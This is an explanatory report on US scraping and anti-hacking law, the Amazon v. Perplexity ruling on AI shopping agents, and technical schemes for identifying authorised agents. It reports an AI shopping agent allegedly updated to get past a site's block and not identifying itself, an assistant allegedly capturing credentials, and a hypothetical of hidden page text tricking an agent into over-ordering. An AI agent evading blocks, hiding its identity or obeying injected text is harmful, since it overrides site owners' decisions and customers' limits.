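Meta lost a scraping case because of the wording of its terms. In 2023 it sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraping tools and scraped data, for collecting information from Facebook and Instagram. Meta had itself paid Bright Data to collect data from other companies' sites. Bright Data had accounts with Meta and had therefore accepted its terms. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen, who had also presided over hiQ's case, ruled for Bright Data. He read the terms as covering what people do as users of Facebook and Instagram, not the collection of public data while logged out, and Meta had no evidence that Bright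 Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the rest of the suit a few weeks later and did not appeal.

In a similar suit that X, formerly Twitter, brought against Bright Data, Judge William Alsup held in May 2024 that X could not use state law, including its contract, to gain a copyright owner's control over its users' posts. The Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. X's users own their posts and give X only a licence to use them, so X could not sue over the copying as a copyright owner. Alsup reasoned that allowing the state-law claims would let each platform write its own copyright rules for material that belongs to its users. His ruling left room for claims about harm to X's servers, which do not depend on who owns the posts, and he later let X amend its complaint to pursue them.

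A more recent order is more favorable to platforms. Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in a California state court for taking Reddit users' posts, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court. In September 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's five claims back to state court. According to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026), she found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and cited 100,000 alleged visits by Anthropic's bots. Her order decides which court will hear the case, and Reddit still has to prove that Anthropic broke the agreement.

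Alsup's reasoning and Thompson's lead to different answers on whether a platform may use its terms to control posts that its users own. The Supreme Court has not resolved the question, so whether a platform can enforce a ban on scraping depends partly on where it sues.

### Suits over bypassing technical protection

Ticketmaster's case against RMG relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's (DMCA) ban on selling circumvention tools. The DMCA also forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A CAPTCHA may count as such a measure even on a page that needs no password, and a successful plaintiff can choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing instead of proving a loss. Platforms could therefore regain much of the control over public pages that they lost under *hiQ*.

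SerpApi scrapes Google's search results and sells the data. Google protects the results with SearchGuard, a system of hidden tests and CAPTCHAs meant to admit people and block programs. Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025, alleging that it got past SearchGuard and sold a service for doing so, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*.

In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on two grounds, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026). Some results pages contain no copyrighted material, so the DMCA does not protect them. Others contain material whose copyright belongs to someone else, and Google had not alleged facts suggesting that it ran SearchGuard with the owners' authority. She let Google try again on the second group.

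Google rewrote its complaint around the licensed material in its results, but she dismissed it again in November. She gave Google until the 30th to fix the problems, or the case would end for good. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. He adds that Google seems to be stopping many scrapers by other means.

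Reddit has done better with a suit about the same barrier, SearchGuard. In its *Complaint* (2025), filed that October, Reddit accused SerpApi, two other companies and the AI search company Perplexity of "industrial-scale" circumvention. It alleges that SerpApi's tool gets past SearchGuard to collect pieces of Reddit posts from Google's results, and that Perplexity uses the tool to feed its answers. Reddit was therefore suing over access to Google's website rather than its own.

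Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York let most of the DMCA claims go ahead on 31 July 2026. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard cannot control access if any person can read the same page. The judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only for its residents. SerpApi also argued that snippets are too short for copyright, but the judge thought that extracts of several sentences could qualify.

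The judge distinguished Google's case because Google had said only that it held licences, whereas Reddit described terms that restricted how Google could use its content and required Google to protect it. Those terms made it plausible that Google ran SearchGuard with Reddit's authority. The law blog internetcases suggests that businesses will be better placed to bring these claims if they document such arrangements clearly.

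The judge dismissed two of Reddit's claims, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because copyright law overrides them. At this stage the judge had to accept Reddit's factual allegations as true, so SerpApi and Perplexity can still dispute what their software did and whether Reddit lost any licensing income because of it.

### What decides a case

The table compares the CFAA rulings. The site's owner had objected to the access in all five disputes, so these objections cannot explain why the results differ.

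| Case | Pages | Whose computer sent the requests | Result under the CFAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craigslist v. 3Taps | Public | The scraper's | Claim could proceed (2013) |
| Facebook v. Power Ventures | Behind a login | The intermediary's | Violation after the letter |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn | Public | The scraper's | Probably no violation |
| Meta v. BrandTotal | Behind a login | The user's, for the extension | No violation by passive collection |
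| Ryanair v. Booking.com | Behind a free login | Contractors' | Claim failed for lack of proven loss |

The most important factor is whether a page requires a login. The 3Taps ruling conflicts with *hiQ*, but *hiQ* prevails in the western states because an appeals court decided it. Legal commentary on JD Supra draws the same distinction from the Ryanair case, concluding that public pages get little protection while pages that require an account may get substantial protection.

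When a site requires a login, a written refusal can make previously tolerated access unlawful. In *Power Ventures*, breaching the terms of service was not enough to create liability, which began only when the site owner sent a letter refusing access. A site owner can send such a letter cheaply and without any particular reason, which gives it great power over any intermediary that logs in from its own servers.

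That power is weaker when the request comes from the user's machine. BrandTotal escaped liability for its extension on this ground, and the Ninth Circuit relied on a similar distinction when it ruled for Perplexity against Amazon. The result can look arbitrary, since a company may collect the same data with the same consent either way.

The plaintiff also has to prove its loss. Facebook met the $5,000 threshold with the time its staff spent dealing with Power. Ticketmaster could not tie that much loss to RMG in 2007, and Ryanair failed in the same way in 2025. A scraper that adds little traffic and triggers no investigation may cause too little technological loss for a civil claim, even if it takes a lot of business from the site.

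### Why so few rulings are final

Many of these decisions came early in a lawsuit. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction, as Whyte did for eBay, predicts who will probably win. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim, as in the 3Taps case, decides only that the plaintiff may try to prove it. Neither ruling binds a judge in another case. An appeals court's published decision binds the trial courts below it, but the parties have to continue the case long enough to get one.

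Parties to scraping cases often have good reasons to stop litigating. Small scrapers run out of money, and an injunction can cut off the data their income depends on. A large platform that has lost before one trial judge may prefer to accept the result, as Meta did with Bright Data, because an appeals court could make the same ruling binding across its whole region. Sometimes the parties would rather do business. Ryanair gained a reseller that accepted its conditions, and Booking.com gained the flights, so neither needed a ruling on free accounts.

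A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and its terms are often secret, so other scrapers may not know what access cost or whether the site would offer them the same deal. hiQ's $500,000 judgment was public, but hiQ agreed to it, so it contains no legal reasoning for other courts to follow.

The Ryanair settlement left open whether a service that requires a free account can revoke a user's access by letter. Bryson treated the account as a barrier to access and a letter from the owner as enough to shut a user out, but *Van Buren* left undecided whether a written refusal can do that. Most shops, airlines and social networks offer such accounts to anyone with an email address.

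## Who is accessing the site when an AI agent acts?

When an AI agent shops through a customer's own browser, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law, probably treats the customer as the one accessing the shop's computers. The Ninth Circuit took that view on 4 August 2026 in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). In most of the scraping cases, the parties argued over whether an intermediary had permission to enter a site. In the Perplexity case, the judges thought the company had probably not entered Amazon's site, so they did not decide whether it had permission.

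### Amazon's objections to Comet

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to Judge Milan Smith's appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon objected again when Comet's Assistant began shopping on its site.

Amazon also tried to keep the Assistant out by technical means. Rallies' *Amazon Wins Injunction Blocking AI Shopping Agent, Orders Customer Data Deletion*, a brief market-news item, reports five warnings from November 2024 onwards, a technical block in August 2025, and a Perplexity update within 24 hours that got past the block. The two companies agree that Amazon at first managed to identify and block the Assistant, but they dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string.

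They do agree that Perplexity chose not to send a string showing that an AI agent was active, which would have let Amazon block the agent.

In a formal demand sent to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon also said that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security.

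Amazon sued a few days later in federal court in California, under the CFAA and a similar state law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts and passing off automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity had already rejected Amazon's claims, saying Amazon was using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

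### What the Assistant sends and receives

The Assistant repeatedly sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives commands back. It may also send the user's request and any relevant browsing history, according to the EFF brief, which the court quoted as the clearest account of the system.

Perplexity's servers work out what to click, but the user's computer sends every request that Amazon receives. Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's, because the Assistant acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity emphasised that the connection comes from the user's computer. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the shop's site. Amazon replied that a browser displays pages, while the Assistant navigates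 them.

### The March 2026 injunction

Judge Maxine Chesney heard Amazon's request for a preliminary injunction in March 2026. She indicated that it was a close call but ruled for Amazon on 9 March, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

She relied on *Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had told the intermediary to stop. Jones Day notes that no court had applied that rule to AI agents before. In her view, Amazon's refusal overrode the permission each customer had given the Assistant.

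Amazon also had to show at least $5,000 of loss. Chesney accepted as loss the hours Amazon employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. If that is correct, a large site can reach the threshold just by trying to keep an agent out.

The order would have barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts, and Rallies reports that it also required Perplexity to delete the data it had obtained from them. Chesney refused to make Amazon post a bond, which would have set aside money to compensate Perplexity if the injunction turned out to be wrong, but she delayed the order for seven days. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit kept the order on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

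The lawyer Kieran McCarthy, who also criticised the Ryanair verdict, called Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. He complained then, and again in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, that she ignored what was new about the case, an agent acting on a user's instructions.

### How the Ninth Circuit reasoned

At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung offered an analogy less favorable to Perplexity. He said one way to see the case was that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which matters because the CFAA punishes only intentional access. Stockopedia carried a report of the exchange. Neither judge dissented from Smith's opinion for the three-judge panel.

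Smith began with the elements of a CFAA claim. The first is that the defendant "intentionally accessed a computer", and the other elements, including permission and loss, matter only if the defendant did that.

He found that earlier cases did not decide the point. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. The trial judge in *BrandTotal* cleared a browser extension because it passively recorded what Facebook sent to the user, whereas the Assistant navigates the site and takes actions there.

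Smith then looked at which computers talk to each other, and found that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

That left open whether Perplexity might enter Amazon's computers through the Assistant, as a burglar might enter a house through a remote-controlled robot. Smith first ruled out the Assistant itself as the one accessing the computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and he read that word to mean a person, citing a dictionary and another federal statute that defines "whoever" to include individuals and companies. However advanced the Assistant is, he wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

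This distinction between a tool and a person only partly answers who is accessing the site. Someone who uses a program to break into a computer is still the one breaking in, and "whoever" includes companies. The court therefore had to decide whose tool the Assistant was.

In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court said that access means entering a computer system itself, or a part of it such as a file or database. Smith applied that definition and concluded that the user enters Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send back instructions, but he found that those activities do not "by themselves" amount to entry. He did not say how much more Perplexity would have to do to count as entering. He also explained only briefly why he rejected Amazon's strongest argument, that a company that chooses each click is also using the tool.

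The rule of lenity helped to fill that gap. It tells courts to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and it applies in this civil case because the CFAA means the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Smith thought Amazon's reading was novel and far from the act's purpose of preventing hacking. That reading could also have made ordinary shoppers criminals, because a customer who used the Assistant would have been helping Perplexity to enter Amazon illegally. He doubted that Congress intended that.

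The state-law claim failed for the same reason, although the CDAFA is broader. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. That wording could cover a company whose servers control what a browser types. Smith addressed the argument in one paragraph and held that the user was still the person causing the access.

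Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. The company said the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. Smith found this too abstract and doubted how much shoppers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. On security, Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks. Only one of the risks the expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. These findings are limited to Amazon's evidence, so another site with a documented attack could do better. Smith added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

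He ended by limiting the ruling. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," he wrote. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law for what the Assistant does, or whether a company with more control over its agent might be accessing the site. It also did not overturn *Power Ventures*, though McCarthy observes that some people had hoped for that decision's "straight-up revocation." According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

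The EFF, which had supported Perplexity, called the interpretation commonsense. Its technical account of Comet is sound, and the court adopted it. But the ruling depends heavily on that account, so it gives less protection to products that work differently.

### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon asked the judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision weakened site owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

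On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court by saying that none of its computers ever accessed Amazon's servers, and alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted this. Amazon has not yet proved the allegation. If it does, the ruling loses its main factual ground, and Chesney could reconsider the CFAA claim on a different record. The amended complaint also relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

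Amazon also used its contract against Meta. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Meta's assistant Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the list of places where Muse could shop. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that continued access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, which they had agreed to. Amazon addressed the message to the customer, whom the Ninth Circuit had just identified as the person accessing the site.

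Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store and that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. It also accuses Muse of scraping account data and says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and can use stored details without seeing them. Both accounts of how Muse handles credentials could be true, because Meta could hold a password in secure storage while keeping it from the language model that runs the agent, which would still be credential sharing.

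An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The same standard would apply to Amazon, because its "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites. Bishop (2026), *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying.

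### If the agent runs in the provider's cloud

Comet had a strong defence because the user's computer made the requests. Other agents work from their provider's machines. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said the agent would work on "its own virtual computer". If a customer logs in to a shop on that computer, a machine under OpenAI's control contacts the shop.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result may differ if the agent contacts a site's servers directly. Those facts look much more like *Power Ventures*. If a court found access, it would then have to consider whether the site permitted it, and under *Power Ventures* the site's written refusal would probably decide that.

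When a customer tells an AI agent to order a saucepan from a shop's website, the instruction is the same whether the agent runs on the customer's laptop or in the provider's data centre. It would be odd if the order counted as hacking only in the second case. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that courts should ask whose task the agent was carrying out. An agent carrying out its user's task would have the same right to access the site as the user, wherever it runs, unless the site could show that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes.

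Wu borrows the idea from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. He also cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a Ninth Circuit case about a company that downloaded Oracle's support materials for Oracle's own customers, using automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The court held that using a forbidden method to take data did not violate the CDAFA if the taking itself was generally permitted.

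Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the Ninth Circuit quoted in *hiQ*, had proposed a similar test for shared passwords. Before the ruling, he repeated it in Kerr (2026), *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post on a law blog hosted by the magazine Reason. He gives the example of an assistant he asked to collect students' assignments from an email account. Legally, he says, "she was me". By contrast, a man named Rich paid an employee of a LendingTree customer for a password and used it to enrich himself. Rich was nobody's agent, so he was in the same position as a thief.

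An errand test gives a sensible answer in the saucepan case, and it would also catch a provider that used the customer's login to gather training data. It might explain the outcome of *Power Ventures* too, since Power's messages invited people to join its own service. But it does not fit the court's reasoning, which required permission from both the users and Facebook, and which trial judges in the western states have to follow.

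The test is also hard for a shop to apply because the shop never sees the customer's instruction. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests that reach its servers and get the rest through discovery. The shop can spot odd behaviour in those requests, such as an agent opening hundreds of unrelated pages, but it can't tell from them what data the provider keeps, and it has to sue before it can use discovery.

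Kerr also asked whether a login is a real gate when a site uses accounts to track customers and target advertisements rather than to protect anything private, a question the court did not reach. An Amazon account holds addresses, payment details and past orders, so Amazon has a better argument that its login is a gate than a shop that demands an email address before showing its prices. An agent searching Amazon's public pages for a pan would not pass a gate until it opened the customer's order history.

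Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's post, drew a comparison to the older Cablevision case, which concerned a service that recorded television remotely for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Although Cablevision is a copyright case, it shows that a judge can treat the customer as the actor even when the company supplies the equipment.

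Goldman's other comparison is Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG. He calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave brokers its software, the brokers ran it, and RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses. He asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning means Ticketmaster should have pursued the brokers instead, or whether RMG's defeat means Amazon should beat Perplexity on other legal grounds.

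The RMG case better supports the idea that Amazon could win on grounds other than the CFAA, because Ticketmaster's injunction rested on contract and copyright claims. A contract claim against Perplexity would require proof that Perplexity itself had agreed to Amazon's terms, as RMG had agreed to Ticketmaster's by using its site. Goldman expects courts to examine closely how much each provider does for its users and to treat the provider as the actor once it crosses a still undefined line. He predicts inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

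Some merchants and providers are avoiding this question by agreeing to let AI agents make purchases. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have written an open standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, through which merchants can sell to customers via AI agents. Wu says that Google and the main payment networks are moving towards similar arrangements. A provider that uses one does not need to argue about who accessed the site, because the merchant has allowed the agent to do so.

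### If the agent runs on a schedule

A customer might ask an agent to buy coffee filters every month, or to buy a certain pan when its price falls below $40. The customer is not at the keyboard when the agent visits the shop. The opinion describes an Assistant that relies on the user's direction, but it does not address how old that direction can be.

If an agent acting on a standing instruction runs on the customer's computer, the browser sends the requests just as it would for an immediate order, and the court's concern about criminalising ordinary shoppers applies equally. Wu's approach would also deal with Hinderaker's question about intent, because it attributes the intent to the person who assigned the errand.

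It is harder to say who is accessing the site when the instruction leaves more to the provider. "Buy these filters on the first of the month" settles almost everything, but "Keep my kitchen stocked" leaves an agent running on Perplexity's or another company's servers to decide what to buy, when and where. Ropes & Gray suggests that the legal analysis may shift as agents gain autonomy and users direct them less. The provider might also visit a shop more often than the task needs, to keep its own price records up to date. It would be making those extra visits for itself, even if it used the customer's standing order to justify them.

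A customer's laptop is often closed when a scheduled task is due, so providers have a good reason to run such agents on their own servers. Scheduled shopping may therefore lose the protection that Comet had, because of where the agent runs rather than because of the schedule itself. The CFAA also has no equivalent of the European banking rules under which a customer's permission expires, so a court would have to decide whether a forgotten instruction from two years ago still counts as permission.

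### If the customer breaks the terms

The Ninth Circuit treated the customer as the person who accesses the site, which made the customer the obvious target for a site that wants to enforce its rules. Amazon's provisions on agents apply to its users, including anyone who uses or allows an agent, but do not address companies such as Perplexity, according to *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

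Amazon can suspend or close a customer's account. IAPP reports that Amazon suspended some accounts at first and then reversed itself. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant, although it was spending heavily on suing Perplexity. A shop loses a customer every time it enforces such a rule, so it has more reason to pursue the provider. Suing a shopper would rarely be worth the cost either, because one pan ordered by an agent causes little loss that a court could compensate.

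Goldman raises the harder issue of whether Amazon could also bring CFAA claims against shoppers, now that the court has named them as the ones entering the site. Amazon probably could not while the shopper's account remains open. Breaking the terms alone did not create liability in *Power Ventures*, and under *Van Buren* someone who may enter a system can do so even for an improper purpose. Wu treats a ban on agents as a rule about how an authorised person enters. He sees a technical block on a particular program the same way, since the customer's password still works.

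A message like the one Muse users saw could test that view. It notifies the customer directly, as Facebook's letter notified Power, and a site might argue that permission to enter with an agent ended when the message appeared. *Van Buren* does not rule out that argument. A site that closes the account would have a much simpler case, because the customer would no longer have a right of entry to pass on, whether they then log in through someone else's account or send an agent to do it.

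## How can a site recognise an authorised agent?

A site can recognise an authorised agent only if the agent's requests carry something the site can check. Banks and shops that run APIs can already check access tokens. For agents that use ordinary web pages, the best-developed method identifies the company behind the agent, but no widely adopted method shows which customer sent it or what limits the customer set.

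When a customer asks an agent to reorder a saucepan they bought last year, the shop may want to know which software is placing the order, so that it can apply the right rules. It may also want to know which company runs that software, so that it can complain to the company or block it. It needs to know which customer the agent is shopping for, so that it can find the old order and charge the right person.

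The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), the non-profit behind the banks' common API standard, divides the problem differently. Its *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) puts the application, its operator and the terms they work under in one layer, the AI model that makes the decisions in another, and the consumer or other agent that delegated the task in a third.

Grouping the software with its operator suits a bank, because the bank's contract binds the company whatever program it runs. But on the open web, one company may run a search crawler, a training-data scraper and a shopping agent, and a shop may want to treat them differently. The model is harder to use for identification, because a shop has no practical way to check which model chose a click. FDX also plans to keep its standards from covering how models work. A bank might still want to know the model's name after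 an incident, if agents built on one model kept falling for the same trick.

FDX says that current methods usually identify one layer, if any. Access tokens do a little more by identifying both a company and a customer. The claim fits "Know Your Agent" checks better, since FDX finds that vendors mostly verify the agent and pay less attention to who authorised it.

### Access tokens

An access token identifies the agent provider because the provider registers with the shop or bank beforehand. It identifies the customer because the shop or bank issues it only after the customer has logged in and approved a list of permissions, called scopes. Many such systems use the OAuth 2.0 standard.

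Scopes describe tasks imprecisely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of "files.read", a scope that lets a program read files but doesn't specify the task, which files it needs, who may receive the contents or when the job ends. A shop's equivalent might let an agent place orders without limiting it to buying one pan. The shop could add a price limit, but it would have to design the limit itself.

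*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth sets an agent's permissions when the incumbent issues the token and takes no account of what the agent does afterwards. An agent may also delegate part of the job to another agent, which may delegate it again. An extension to OAuth can record that chain, but it does not automatically narrow the permissions at each step.

Scopes are also harder to set for general-purpose assistants. A budgeting app needs much the same data every day, but a customer may ask an assistant about spending today and mortgages tomorrow. FDX warns that if APIs can't accommodate such changes, agents may go back to scraping with the customer's password.

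Attackers can also steal tokens. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published final guidelines on protecting them. But the main difficulty for a shopping agent is that each site has to build an API and register each provider. An agent that might visit any of thousands of shops can't count on them all doing so.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a site identify an agent without earlier dealings with the agent's provider. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

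The provider creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.

When the agent asks a shop for a page, its software signs the request. The signature covers at least the name of the shop's site, the address where the provider publishes its key, a creation time and an expiry time. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. The shop fetches the public key from the provider's address, checks the signature and can keep a copy of the key for later visits. If the signature matches, the shop can log, slow down, admit or block all requests signed with a key from that address.

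A valid signature proves only that someone holding the provider's key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether the request is authorised. If a shop blocks a provider, the provider can start again from a new address. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their programs from one visit to the next.

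The minimum signature has gaps that matter for purchases. Someone who copies it could reuse it on any page of the same site until it expires, unless the agent also signs the page's address. It also does not cover the body of the request, where an order form usually puts the product and quantity. An agent can also sign a digest, a short fingerprint of the body, but the draft does not require it. If a thief obtains the private key, the provider can remove the public key from its site, but then has to wait for every shop to refresh its copy.

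The draft also leaves out delegation. A signed request tells the shop which provider's key signed it, but not which customer wants the pan.

### Delegation credentials

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed connecting the agent to the customer with three linked tokens. The customer logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms people's identity to other sites, such as the one behind a "sign in with Google" button. It issues a token describing the customer, as it does for ordinary logins. The customer also registers the agent there, perhaps automatically when creating it, and the agent gets its own identity token.

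The customer then signs a delegation token that refers to both identity tokens. It can contain the agent's limits, an expiry time and an address where a site can check whether the customer has withdrawn permission. The agent presents all three tokens to the shop, which checks that they match and that the request falls within the limits.

The limits are hard to write because people give instructions in ordinary language, which South and colleagues consider too ambiguous to enforce by itself. They suggest that a language model turn the instruction into formal rules, which the customer then reviews. Formal rules work best for things a computer can list, such as the sites or files an agent may use. An instruction like "don't spend too much" has to be turned into a specific amount. Asking the customer to approve every unusual step would avoid some of these problems, but people who see many prompts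 start approving them without reading.

Researchers have since proposed more precise versions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes SUDP, a system in which a custodian holds the customer's login details and carries out only the operation the customer approved, so the agent never holds the password. The emerging industry standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other cover logins and broad permissions, but do not tie authority to particular operations in this way.

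### Payment networks

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets an agent and, if it approves, gives it a key to sign its requests to shops.

*Securing agentic commerce*, a Cloudflare blog post by Lohe and Allen, explains how Visa built its system for recognising agents on Web Bot Auth. Visa keeps the directory of public keys, so a shop that finds an agent's key there knows that Visa approved the agent. A label in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Each signature also contains a nonce, a value the agent uses only once, so a shop can reject a copied request. Other signed data can identify the customer and carry payment details. Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly, with its own directory.

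A shop can have Cloudflare check agents' signatures. Lohe and Allen describe a planned rule that would admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard while stopping most other automated traffic. Cloudflare sells bot protection, so it benefits if shops adopt this arrangement, but a small shop could hardly check the signatures more cheaply itself.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the customer's instruction. In the version launched in 2025, the customer signs a "mandate", a record that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. A cart mandate covers a particular basket at a particular price. An intent mandate covers a purchase the agent will make later, within stated conditions such as a maximum price. If an agent ordered ten pans, the mandate would help show whether the customer had asked for them.

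*Agentic commerce needs an identity layer*, a blog post by Didit, which sells identity checks, warns against treating these schemes as interchangeable. Visa's scheme helps a shop decide whether to trust the agent, while a mandate records what the customer agreed to, and a shop could use both.

### Adoption and NIST's work

Some large companies already use Web Bot Auth. A personal blog's explainer, *web-bot-auth*, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and that Google is experimenting with signatures. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel, a web-hosting company, can check these signatures. It is unclear how much agent traffic is signed, but Meunier and Major note that most web requests are not.

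The standard is also behind schedule. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in October 2025. The explainer gave April 2026 as the deadline for submitting the specifications for approval, but Meunier and Major's September version was still a working-group draft.

NIST's work on agent identity started with agents inside companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February, proposed a project to show how businesses could apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents. NIST asked for advice on basic questions, including how to connect an agent's identity to a person's and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work,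 so the project would not cover the saucepan order, where the shop does not control the customer's agent.

The paper received more than 600 responses, and NIST plans a demonstration project, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a blog post drawing on the responses, NIST warned that many of the security problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. Booth (2026) followed in October with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. None of this yet gives a shop a standard for recognising a stranger's agent.

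### One saucepan, four schemes

Suppose the customer lets an agent buy one pan, for at most $80, by tonight. The way the agent accesses the site determines what the shop can tell about the order.

With a shared password, the shop can identify the account but not who is logging in, and it doesn't know about the $80 limit. It can block the computer's address or require a new password.

If the agent runs in the customer's own browser, the shop may not notice that software is choosing the clicks. The shop can end the session or close the account, but both measures affect the customer, who may log in again and restart the agent.

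With a scoped token, the shop knows the provider, the customer and the permissions (here, to read past orders and place new ones). It may not know that an AI agent is making the request, because an agent and an ordinary script look identical when they use the same credentials, as FDX observes of bank APIs. The shop can enforce the $80 limit only if its API supports such limits.

With a signed request and a delegation credential, the agent uses the shop's ordinary pages. The provider signs each request, and the agent attaches the customer's credential, which authorises it to buy one pan for up to $80. The shop checks both signatures and that the credential names this agent. It then has to match the customer to an account, perhaps by email address. If hidden text on a page tricks the agent into ordering ten pans, the shop can refuse the order because it exceeds the customer's limit, but it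 could not tell if the agent had chosen the wrong pan for $70.

| Scheme | What the shop learns | What it does not learn | What it can revoke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared password | The customer's account | Who is logging in, and the limits | The password, for every service using it |
| Customer's own browser | The customer's account | That an agent is acting, and the limits | The session or the whole account |
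| Scoped token | Provider, customer and broad permissions | Possibly that an agent is acting, and the exact task | One token, or all the provider's tokens |
| Signed request with delegation | Provider, agent, customer and stated limits | Whether the agent understood the task | Its acceptance of the provider or the credential |

The combination in the last row is not yet a common standard. Web Bot Auth does not define a delegation credential, but it lets an agent sign extra information in a request, which could include one. Visa's protocol comes close because it links an approved agent to a customer and a payment.

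### The disclosure problem

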